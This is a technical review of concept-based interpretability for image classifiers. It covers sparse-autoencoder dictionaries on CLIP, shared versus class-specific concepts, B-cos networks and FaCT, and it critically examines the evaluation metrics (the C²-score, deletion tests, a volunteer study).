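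In the reverse experiment, they kept only the most active entries of the true class, and accuracy rose with the number they kept. This result is harder to interpret because the true label determines which entries remain, so the choice can reveal the class, as with the gate of Liang and colleagues. Keeping only the bus entries for a picture of a bus removes evidence for other classes that would normally count against the bus class in CLIP's prediction.

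### Old concepts with new effects

Lim and colleagues also examined what happens to the concepts when CLIP learns a new task. CLIP computes a vector for each class name and chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's, so it has no output layer for specific classes such as flowers or aircraft. MaPLe, a method from 2023, adapts CLIP using a few labelled pictures of each class. It adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs and early layers of the image and text encoders, leaving CLIP's own weights unchanged.

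Adaptation could improve accuracy by making CLIP recognise new features or by changing which classes the existing features support. To find out which, Lim and colleagues applied the same dictionary before and after adaptation and compared the entries that were highly active on each class in eleven datasets. The table shows the average number of entries per class for four of these datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Highly active both times | Newly active | No longer active |
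|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Flowers102 | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the most active entries stayed practically the same. In nine of the eleven datasets, a class gained fewer than 0.25 highly active entries on average. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. In the contribution formula, u(w·v), the vectors of the class names correspond to w. Training can change these vectors, and therefore a concept's effect on each class, without changing when the concept is active.

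Results on classes outside the table fit this explanation. MaPLe learned from only half of the classes in each dataset, and the table covers that half. On the other half of Flowers102, accuracy fell from 69.3 to 68.4 percent. If CLIP had become better at recognizing petals and leaves in general, accuracy on these flowers would probably have risen too.

EuroSAT is the main exception. There, entries for aerial photographs were active before and after adaptation, but some class-specific entries became active only afterwards. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to detect new concepts when the images are very unlike ordinary photographs.

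A dictionary trained on the original CLIP might have no entry for a feature that appears only after adaptation, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. Lim and colleagues partly addressed this by training a second dictionary on a CLIP that MaPLe had adapted to ImageNet. Switching off entries gave consistent results with both dictionaries. But the gain from adaptation was small on ImageNet, so this check is weaker evidence about datasets where adaptation changed more.

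### Single-class concepts in some datasets, shared ones in others

Other researchers have reported very different amounts of concept sharing. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet18 together with a small set of concepts, which a single layer computes from the network's features. They trained the concepts to reconstruct the image and to give the same class prediction as the network, but did not assign them to classes.

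On CIFAR-10, the images that activated each concept most strongly came from a single class. On ImageNet, one concept covered tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cats, and another covered wolves and dogs. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets, because CIFAR-10's classes share few high-level features.

But the number of concepts also differed. CIFAR-10 had ten concepts for ten classes, so giving each class its own concept was an easy solution. ImageNet had only 100 concepts for 1,000 classes, yet these alone predicted the right class for about 59 percent of the pictures, so classes had to share them. CIFAR-10's classes also have more in common than the explanation suggests. Deer and horses, for example, shared "hooves" in the bottleneck model of Zhao and colleagues.

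In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. The network had learned to classify Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with little in common, such as churches, golf balls and English springer spaniels. Flovik averaged each entry's activation over the pictures of each class and found that one entry dominated each class. A vision transformer gave a similar result. Entries with weaker activations often represented details, such as the surface of a golf ball or part of a golf club, and some of these details occurred in more than one class.

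Flovik then repeated the analysis on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the same kind of network and the same autoencoder settings. The entries overlapped much more. One was strongly active on babies, boys and girls, but another was still active mainly on aquarium fish.

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP to improve its classifications without labels. For the 200 bird species of CUB, they report how often two of the 3,072 entries were active on each species. One of them, entry 511, seems to represent a grey upper side and a white underside. It was active on 29 of 30 western gulls, 27 of 30 California gulls and 25 of 30 herring gulls, but also on 23 of 30 mallards and 23 of 30 least terns. It was almost never active on warblers or hummingbirds.

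Entry 3067 seems to represent a white throat and a dark eye. It was active on 60 percent of the pictures of ringed kingfishers, 40 percent of those of white-breasted kingfishers and 23 percent of those of scissor-tailed flycatchers. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe it as a feature that crosses biological groups and call the gull entry class-specific, but the counts support a weaker contrast. Four of the five species with the highest rates for entry 3067 are kingfishers, and the gull entry was active on at least 70 percent of the pictures of ten species. The gull entry can be called "class-specific" only if "class" means a group of similar species rather than one of the 200 labels.

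### Whether the number of classes explains the difference

| Work | Dataset | Classes | Similar classes | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | A few pairs | One class each |
| Sarkar and colleagues | ImageNet | 1,000 | Many | Shared by related animals |
| Flovik | Imagenette | 10 | Hardly any | One dominant entry per class, some shared details |
| Flovik | CIFAR-100 | 100 | Many | More sharing |
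| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CUB | 200 | Nearly all | Two entries, both active on several species |

The datasets with ten classes gave mostly single-class concepts, and the larger ones gave more shared concepts. Larger datasets also contain more similar classes, so the increase in sharing could be due to the number of classes, their similarity, or both. An experiment with ten species of gull could help separate these effects. If similarity matters more, the species should share concepts even though there are only ten classes.

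Flovik's comparison is the most direct because the method stayed the same. But a dictionary of fixed size has a tenth as many entries per class when the number of classes rises from ten to 100, which could also make classes share more entries. A shortage of entries cannot explain the sharing on CUB, where the dictionary had about 15 entries per species and some were still active on several species.

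The network's training is another possible reason. Flovik measured the entries on the same classes his networks had learned to separate, using activations from just before the output layer. Leavitt and Morcos found that class-selective directions persist in late layers even when training penalises selective units. Chatzoudis and colleagues used CLIP, which learned from captions rather than from the names of 200 bird species.

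How entries are chosen also matters. Flovik ranked entries by their mean activation on a class, which favours those that respond to nearly every picture of it. An entry for a detail that appears in a tenth of the pictures ranks low, even if it is decisive when it appears. Sarkar and colleagues judged concepts from the pictures that activated them most strongly, which can all come from one class even when weaker activations are spread over many classes.

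### A tower shared by churches and petrol pumps

Even in Imagenette, Flovik found an entry that was active on two very different classes. It responded to tower-like shapes, which occur in pictures of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. He tested its effect by changing the weights of the output layer:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|).

Here w is the weight from a unit to a class, c is the size of that unit's component in the entry's vector, and α is the strength of the change. If w is 2 and c is 0.5, the new weight is 1 for α = 1 and 0 for α = 2. Units with c = 0 keep their weights. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the entry.

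When Flovik used this method on the dominant entry for "church", accuracy on churches fell almost to zero and accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. The tower entry was active on both churches and petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left accuracy on churches about the same, perhaps because churches have other recognisable features, such as steeples and stained glass. Strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps.

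Accuracy on chainsaws instead rose slightly when the tower entry was weaker. Flovik suggests that the network treats towers as evidence against chainsaws. Another explanation is that the method changes weights from whole units, which other entries also use. Weakening the tower entry therefore also weakens parts of other features, some of which may have lowered the chainsaw score.

### Groups of filters that point to several classes

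Researchers can also look for concepts that classes share in the network's own filters, without a dictionary. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas did this in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* by applying pattern mining to the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and ResNet50. Pattern mining finds items that often occur together, such as products in shopping baskets.

For each picture, a heat map shows which regions supported the prediction. The method cuts out the most important patches and lists the filters most active on each one, together with the predicted class. It then searches each class's lists for groups of filters that often occur together. A group found for only one class is class-specific, and a group found for several is class-shared. In an illustration of the method, filters 92, 274 and 288 form a group shared by "Siberian husky" and "standard poodle".

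The division depends on a threshold. Meynen and colleagues required a group to appear in at least half of the lists. If a group appeared in 55 percent of the husky patches and 45 percent of the poodle patches, the method would connect it only with huskies, although the two classes use it almost equally.

In ResNet50, one pair of filters responded to similar patches from Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. This kind of overlap made Herdt and Otero Baguer's per-class lists for huskies and malamutes so similar. A group of filters in VGG16 responded to patches from artichokes, pineapples, figs, sea anemones and bees, and another pair in ResNet50 responded to patches from fish and ambulances. The fish and ambulance patches may share a pattern that people overlook, or the filters may respond to unrelated things.

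Meynen and colleagues then removed the filters they had found for each class and measured accuracy on that class:

| Filters removed | VGG16: average number | VGG16: accuracy | ResNet50: average number | ResNet50: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6% | 0 | 76.1% |
| Random | 10 | 71.4% | 10 | 76.1% |
| Pattern mining | 10.2 | 45.7% | 10.2 | 68.6% |
| Older method, class-related filters only | 5.4 | 50.5% | 5.4 | 69.7% |

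The filters clearly matter, since removing ten random ones had almost no effect. But removing about half as many filters chosen by the older method, which does not look for shared filters, did nearly as much damage. The test also did not measure the effect on the other classes. Removing the shared dog filters should harm the classification of all four breeds, and measuring this would have shown whether the filters are shared in their effect as well as in their activity.

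### Concept vectors from 50,000 images

In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) extracted concepts from all of ImageNet at once and measured their effects on several classes. They ran 50,000 pictures through ResNet50 and took one activation vector per layer from each picture. They sampled positions in proportion to their contribution to the output, because uniformly random positions would mostly show background such as sky. They then clustered the vectors and used the centre of each cluster as a concept vector.

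Generalised integrated gradients estimates how much each concept contributes to a class or to a concept in a later layer. It increases the activations gradually from zero to their actual size, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the result by the concept's coefficient. When a score is a weighted sum, ordinary integrated gradients gives the contribution u(w·v). The generalised method extends such estimates to earlier layers, where no simple formula exists.

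In one of the network's later layers, a concept that Kim and colleagues call "bird chest" contributed to both the "house finch" and "junco" classes. In an earlier layer, one concept helped the network recognise juncos, but the picture closest to it showed a girl's head. The other close matches suggest that this concept represents round heads in general, though someone who had collected only pictures of juncos could easily have named it "junco head".

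These examples show that sharing occurs but not how common it is, because Kim and colleagues chose which concepts to display and did not count the classes that each one affects. The number of clusters may also limit sharing. They used eight clusters, each a concept, for every channel in the layer, or 8,192 for a layer with 1,024 channels. With 50,000 vectors, each cluster contains only about six on average, so wheels from hundreds of pictures could easily end up in several clusters.

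### How one wheel becomes a bus wheel and a car wheel

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, because they are trained to give descriptions that are short as well as accurate. Suppose every patch shows one of three parts (a wheel, a window or a headlight) on one of ten kinds of vehicle. The network represents each part and each kind of vehicle by its own unit vector, and these vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The activation for a patch is the sum of its part vector and its vehicle vector, so a bus wheel is "wheel" plus "bus".

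| Dictionary | Entries needed | Active per patch | Total size of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and vehicles separately | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Every combination | 30 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reproduce every patch perfectly. If dictionary vectors have length 1, a combination such as "bus wheel" needs one coefficient of √2 (about 1.41), while the separate entries need two coefficients of 1. Penalising the total size of the coefficients or limiting the number of active entries therefore favours the 30 combinations. A dictionary with only 13 entries, however, has to store the shared wheel to reproduce all the patches. In this example, a larger dictionary makes concepts look more class-specific even though the network has not changed.

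Real activations are less tidy, but the settings still change the descriptions considerably. Lim and colleagues varied the settings for a larger CLIP model, using only the vector that represents the whole image. "Size" is the number of dictionary entries divided by the length of that vector.

| Size | Sparsity penalty | Active entries | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00008 | 35.7 | 0.0028 |
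| 64 | 0.00008 | 29.5 | 0.0026 |
| 128 | 0.00008 | 28.4 | 0.0025 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 5.6 | 0.0069 |
| 64 | 0 | 17,571 | 0.0000 |

Making the dictionary four times as large reduced the number of active entries by about a fifth but barely changed the error, so the error is a poor guide to the right size. With a penalty ten times as strong, a picture had fewer than six active entries. A street scene with a bus can easily contain more than six features, so some would have to merge or disappear. The comparison does not include label entropy, so it cannot show whether the entries became more class-specific.

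Flovik describes a similar effect of the penalty. When it was too weak, several entries were active for each class, and when it was too strong, some classes had no active entry of their own. Getting one dominant entry per class therefore depends partly on setting the penalty between these extremes. Chatzoudis and colleagues also warn that a sparse autoencoder often splits what people would regard as a single feature across several entries.

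Entries also vary between training runs. Flovik trained ten autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points, and each produced a different set of entries. Some of this variation may be trivial, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Weakening the dominant entry for "church" still had almost the same effect in all ten cases, so the network's dependence on that direction was more stable than the dictionary as a whole. Flovik tested only dominant entries across the runs, so the results do not show whether a weaker, shared entry such as the tower would appear every time.

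## FaCT and the explanation of a misclassification with shared concepts

A dictionary fitted to a trained network only approximates its activations, and whatever the dictionary misses can still affect the class scores. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid this problem by making the dictionary part of the network. In their model, FaCT (faithful concept traces), the class scores depend only on the concepts, and all classes use the same dictionary. In one example, they explain why a network misclassified basketball as volleyball.

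### B-cos layers

In the last hidden layer, a concept's contribution to a logit is u(w·v). A concept from an earlier layer passes through more layers, whose biases and nonlinear steps make its contribution hard to determine. FaCT therefore uses B-cos layers, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced in *B-cos Networks* as a replacement for ordinary layers.

An ordinary unit computes w·a from its weights w and its input a, usually adds a bias, and applies a function such as ReLU. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and computes

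(w·a) × |cos(w, a)|^(B − 1),

where cos(w, a) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and B is a fixed number. With B = 2, an input that points in the same direction as w produces an output equal to the input's full length. At an angle of 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the output is only a quarter of that length. To produce large outputs, the weights have to become similar to the patterns they detect.

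For a given input, the cosine factor is a fixed number. Multiplying the weights by it turns the unit's calculation into a weighted sum. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrices of successive layers multiply into a single matrix. Every logit is therefore an exact weighted sum of the inputs, although the weights change from image to image.

The sum is exact only if the layers have no biases, because a bias adds an amount to a logit that doesn't come from any input. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested small networks with biases and found that in some of them, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest scores. The convolutional B-cos networks they recommend have no biases in their layers. Training adds the same constant, about −6.9, to each of the 1,000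 ImageNet logits before converting them into probabilities, so it can't change which class scores highest.

Networks without B-cos layers can also give exact sums. A ReLU network without biases computes a weighted sum for each image, because ReLU multiplies each value by 1 or 0. But as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, the weights in such a network don't generally show how well the input matches what the network has learned. The practical advantage of B-cos layers is that people can more easily recognise the patterns in the weights.

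### A dictionary inside the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues start with B-cos networks trained on ImageNet: a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They leave the networks' weights unchanged and collect activation vectors from a chosen layer, favouring positions in the image that contributed most to the predicted class. They then train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these vectors. It has 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and most versions keep only the 16 or 32 largest coefficients active at each position. Like the networks, the autoencoder has no biases.

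When FaCT classifies an image, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the later layers receive nothing else. The logit of class c is then

z(c) = Σ over concepts k [Σ over positions i of w(c, k, i)·u(k, i)],

where u(k, i) is the coefficient of concept k at position i, and w(c, k, i) is the weight that the later layers give it for this image. The part in square brackets is the concept's contribution. The contributions add up to the whole logit, with no bias or reconstruction error left over.

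The same calculation can trace a concept back to the pixels that activated it, or to concepts in an earlier layer. In a school bus example, an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the "school bus" logit. An early concept for curves contributed 2.9 percent of the activation of a later wheel concept, which several classes share. In vision transformers, the pixel contributions don't sum exactly to the concept's activation, because the network adds information about each patch's position to the image. It does so before the layers with dictionaries, so the sum of concept contributions is not affected.

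Discarding the reconstruction error makes the explanation exact for FaCT, but it also makes FaCT a different network from the one it was built from. FaCT's ImageNet accuracy was less than three points below that of the original B-cos network at every layer tested. B-cos networks are also slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. Böhle and colleagues measured a loss of 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for DenseNet-121 with standard training. FaCT can therefore be more than three points less accurate than an ordinary network.

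The extra computing time is small. A DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without a dictionary and between 108 and 112 seconds with one. A larger obstacle is that FaCT can't explain an ordinary classifier already in use. The owner would have to replace the classifier, as with the gated networks of Liang and colleagues.

### A basketball game labelled "volleyball"

The misclassified picture shows basketball, but a FaCT version of DenseNet-121 labelled it "volleyball". Heat maps for the two logits did not make clear why the network confused the two sports. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore calculated how much each concept in the last block contributed to each logit, and selected six from the 12 largest contributors to each.

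Four concepts, which seem to show balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts, and limbs, contributed to both logits. Of the other two, one contributed to "volleyball" and the other to "basketball". The images that activated the jersey concept most strongly included both sports. The jersey concept is therefore shared in three ways: it comes from a dictionary trained on all classes, responds to both sports, and raises both scores.

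The four shared concepts help explain why both logits were high, but they don't by themselves explain why "volleyball" won. That depends on the differences between contributions. The following invented numbers show how the two can differ:

| Concept | Added to "volleyball" | Added to "basketball" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Jersey | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Sports shirt | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
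| Limbs | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Volleyball only | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Basketball only | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

In this example, the shared concepts supply 7 of the 10 points for "volleyball" but only 0.5 of its 2-point lead. The other 1.5 points come from the two concepts that each affect only one logit. Shared concepts don't always cancel out, because one can raise one logit more than the other, as the jersey does here.

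Parchami-Araghi and colleagues expressed each contribution for the real picture as a percentage of the total positive contribution to the same logit. These percentages can mislead readers who compare classes. In the table, the ball adds 2 points to each logit, but this is 20 percent of the "volleyball" logit and 25 percent of the "basketball" logit, so the ball looks like evidence for basketball. Subtracting one class's contributions from the other's avoids this problem, and is possible because FaCT's contributions add up exactly to each logit.

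Böhle and colleagues had already subtracted explanations in this way, but for pixels. They found B-cos networks in which the edges of the picture raised the scores of all classes. The heat maps showed this correctly, but raising every class's score by the same amount does not change the decision. Subtracting each pixel's average contribution over all classes removed the edges from the heat maps and left mostly the object. A concept can likewise contribute a lot to a class's logit without helping to distinguish that class from the others.

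The two single-class concepts are also hard to interpret. CLIP-Dissect names concepts automatically by comparing their activations with CLIP's responses to common words. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues picked the best of its top three names for each concept. They named the two single-class concepts "volleyball" and "basketball", the concept for people in sports shirts "rugby", and the one for limbs "flexible". If the first two names are accurate, part of the explanation is that the network chose "volleyball" because its volleyball concept was active. A heat map can show what activated that concept, but the name adds little to the class label.

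### The same picture explained with CRAFT

For comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CRAFT to the same picture. CRAFT factorises the activations of one class at a time, so it produced separate lists of concepts for volleyball and basketball. The concepts were easy to understand, and both lists contained what looks like a floor. But the explanation didn't connect the two, so a reader can't tell whether the network uses one floor feature for both sports or a different one for each.

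The Sobol indices next to the concepts don't show this either, because each is a share of the variation in its own class's logit. Even if the indices were equal, the floor could add a different number of points to each logit.

The example shows something that a shared dictionary can reveal and separate lists cannot, but it is not a controlled comparison. It uses a single picture that the researchers chose, and FaCT explained a B-cos DenseNet-121 while CRAFT explained an ordinary ResNet-50. The network, the dictionary or the selection of concepts could explain why the floor is not among FaCT's six concepts.

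A better test would apply both kinds of extraction to the same network and many misclassified images. It could also include a version of CRAFT that factorises volleyball and basketball pictures together, which would give the two sports a shared list of concepts without a sparse autoencoder. If this version explained the confusion as well as FaCT, the benefit would come from extracting concepts jointly and not from FaCT's other features.

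### Narrow and shared concepts in one dictionary

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also calculated the concept-label entropy of FaCT's concepts. The late blocks of both DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer contained low-entropy concepts, which are active on few classes, and high-entropy concepts, which are active on many.

A concept for fox heads was active on only two classes, so its entropy is at most log 2, or 0.69. Concepts for animal eyes, fur and white shirts were active on many more classes. So a dictionary that can share concepts still contains narrow ones, such as one for the brown fur of Saint Bernards. In DenseNet-121, an earlier block had a larger proportion of high-entropy concepts, which fits the tendency of early layers to represent simpler features.

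These results contradict the assumption that all concepts in late layers belong to single classes. They are weaker evidence of how much the network itself shares concepts between classes, because a dictionary's size and sparsity affect how it divides features. Dictionaries with different sparsity settings agreed only partly, with stability scores of 0.76 in an early block of DenseNet-121 and 0.70 in the last. A widely active concept, such as the one for white shirts, does not necessarily affect the logits of many classes, but FaCT's contributions could be used to check whether it does.

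### The C²-score

High entropy alone can't distinguish a concept for white shirts from one that responds to shirts, fish and bridges. Labels for object parts are too incomplete to tell them apart, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues developed the C²-score, which measures without such labels whether a concept highlights similar things in different pictures.

They describe the highlighted areas with DINOv2, a separate vision network whose features are good at matching corresponding parts of different pictures. Another model enlarges these features so that every pixel has a vector h. The concept's heat map gives each pixel a weight A, and the weights add up to 1. For image I, the highlighted area is then represented by

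e(I) = Σ over pixels A·h.

If the heat map covers only a wheel, e(I) is an average of the features of that wheel. If it is spread over half the picture, e(I) mixes the wheel with everything around it. Each image also has a number s(I), its share of the concept's total activation. The concept's consistency is

Σ over pairs of different images I, J of s(I)·s(J)·cos(e(I), e(J)).

Images that activate the concept strongly count more, and the result is high when their highlighted areas have similar features.

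Consistency depends heavily on which images are compared. Two random patches from pictures of volleyball are more alike than a patch of a volleyball court and a patch of a fish. This would favor per-class methods, whose concepts only have to be consistent within one class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore subtract the consistency of a random concept, which highlights a random area of every image in the same set. This baseline was 0.0005 over all classes and an average of 0.4008 within each of the 1,000 classes.

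Helmets and muzzles, which occur in many classes, received high C²-scores. When entropy is high, a high score therefore suggests a concept that classes share, while a low score suggests a mixture of unrelated things. However, the score depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, which may not capture similarities that people or the classifier can detect.

### Whether the score treats class-specific concepts fairly

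The subtraction gives the two kinds of concept different maximum scores. Consistency cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible C²-score is about 1.00 (1 − 0.0005) for a shared concept and about 0.60 (1 − 0.4008) for a class-specific concept with the average baseline. A perfectly consistent class-specific concept can therefore score lower than a shared concept with a consistency of 0.65.

FaCT's concepts in the last block of ResNet-50 had an average C²-score of 0.37. To match it, a CRAFT concept would need a consistency of about 0.77 within its class, more than twice that of the average FaCT concept. This may be fair, because consistency is much easier to achieve within one class. Without any subtraction, random areas from a single class would score 0.40, higher than the average FaCT concept's 0.37.

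The problem with subtraction is that an increase from 0 to 0.37 counts the same as one from 0.40 to 0.77. One could instead divide the increase by the largest increase possible, as Cohen's kappa does for agreement between two raters. The shared concept would still score 0.37, but the class-specific one would score 0.37/0.60, or 0.62. Neither correction is obviously right, and the choice between them can determine which method scores higher.

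The number of images creates a smaller problem. Because the formula leaves out comparisons of an image with itself, the weights for n equally active images add up to only 1 − 1/n. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues evaluated each concept on the top 5 percent of the test images that activated it, but on at least ten images if that many were available. Each class has only 50 test images, so a CRAFT concept would usually be tested on ten. Under the formula as published, the concept's maximum consistency would then be 0.9, which lowers its maximum C²-score to about 0.50. A shared concept active on 2,000 images would be tested on 100, and its maximum consistency would be 0.99.

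A concept in FaCT's dictionary gets the baseline for all classes even if it is active on only one class. Suppose FaCT and CRAFT each had a concept for ping-pong balls that highlighted the same pixels in the same pictures, with a consistency of 0.70. FaCT's concept would score 0.70 and CRAFT's about 0.30. FaCT's concept does have to stay inactive on images of other classes, but the score doesn't test CRAFT's concept on those images.

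It would be fairer to test both methods' concepts on the same images, either by applying CRAFT's vectors to pictures of every class or by testing FaCT's concepts within one class at a time. The first test would go beyond what CRAFT's vectors are meant to do, which is to describe only one class. The second would not measure FaCT's main advantage, so it would make sense to report both results.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found FaCT's concepts more consistent than CRAFT's, but the different limits make it hard to judge by how much. CRAFT's heat maps are also coarser, and its concepts again came from an ordinary ResNet-50 instead of a B-cos one. Comparing FaCT's concepts with single channels of the B-cos network is more reliable, because both use the baseline for all classes. In the last block of ResNet-50, the average score rose from 0.09 for channels to 0.37 for FaCT's concepts. On the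 bird dataset CUB, it rose from 0.32 to 0.58 in the last block of a ResNet-34, while accuracy fell by less than one point.

### Deleting concepts in order of importance

FaCT's contributions add up exactly to the score, but they are still worth testing because they do not predict what happens when a concept is removed. The weights of B-cos layers depend on their input, so removing one concept can change the contribution of another. Suppose a unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) receives activations of 3 for a ball concept and 4 for a floor concept. The cosine between the weights and the input is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The ball contributes all of this and the floor contributes nothing. Deleting the floor changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

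A concept with a contribution of zero can therefore affect the score by weakening the others. To test how well contributions predict the effect of deletion, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues set concepts to zero one by one, starting with the most important. They used eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. If the ranking is good, the logit should fall quickly. Because every class uses the same concepts, they also measured how much overall accuracy fell.

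Both fell faster with FaCT's contributions than with rankings by Sobol indices or saliency, especially in early layers. Saliency uses only the gradient of the logit, which measures how much the logit would change if a concept became slightly more active, but not how active the concept already is. A concept that is absent from a picture can therefore rank high, although deleting it changes nothing.

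*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), which also uses this deletion test, argues that four other methods are optimal when the concepts come from the last hidden layer. One of them, Gradient-Input, multiplies the gradient by the concept's activation. If the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, the result is u(w·v), the ordinary concept contribution. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not compare FaCT with these four methods, so the test shows an advantage only over two common scores.

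### The cost of scoring a large dictionary

To limit computation, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only four rounds of sampling instead of 32, so the Sobol ranking was also less precise than it is in CRAFT. Each round takes roughly one pass through the later layers for each concept. For each image, 32 rounds would therefore take about 500 passes with 16 concepts, about 262,000 with 8,192 concepts, and twice that with 16,384. Even with four rounds, the 400 images required about 13 million passes.

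FaCT needs less compute than Sobol indices because one forward pass and one backward pass per logit give the contributions of all concepts at once. Gradient-Input needs equally little, so compute is a reason to avoid Sobol indices but not shared dictionaries.

A large dictionary can also produce a long explanation. If the last block divides an image into 7 by 7 positions and 16 concepts are active at each, up to 784 different concepts can be active in one image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that far fewer are enough to cover 80 percent of the positive contribution to a logit, but an explanation limited to those concepts omits part of the exact sum.

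### Concepts that are active on every image

In early layers, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts active on every image. They suspect that these represent the average activation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can store this average in its bias, but FaCT's autoencoder has no bias and must use dictionary entries instead.

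Such entries are shared by every class, but they don't describe a recognisable feature of any image. An entry that is about equally active everywhere has close to the maximum entropy, so counting high-entropy entries can exaggerate how many meaningful concepts the classes share. These entries also make the deletion test harder to interpret, because a ranking can do well just by putting these few first. When the researchers protected them from deletion, the collapse disappeared. FaCT's contributions still ranked the remaining concepts better than saliency or Sobol indices did.

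### What the volunteers could interpret

Exact contributions are of little use if people can't recognise the concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts from DenseNet-121 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study included 100 early and 100 late FaCT concepts, and 30 early and 30 late channels of the B-cos network. Each question showed the ten images that activated a concept most strongly, and the volunteers judged whether the images shared a single understandable feature.

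The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers. The study did not include CRAFT, so it doesn't show whether shared concepts are easier to understand than class-specific ones. It measured how understandable the concepts seemed, whereas Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helped people predict a network's output.

The study did support the C²-score. For the late concepts, each volunteer's ratings had a positive rank correlation with the scores. The correlation was above 0.4 for 33 of the 38 volunteers and above 0.7 for 20.

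Volunteers rated some FaCT concepts with heat maps and others without. Concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heat maps were rated higher with them, and those from the early layer gained about half a point on average. A concept that responded to upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points. Part of the average gain may be due to chance. The volunteers were divided into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a concept, and concepts selected for unusually low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them.

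Some concepts still received low ratings, and their contributions count towards the logit as much as any others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest training the network and dictionary together to favour interpretable concepts. They leave open whether a network without uninterpretable concepts could be as accurate.
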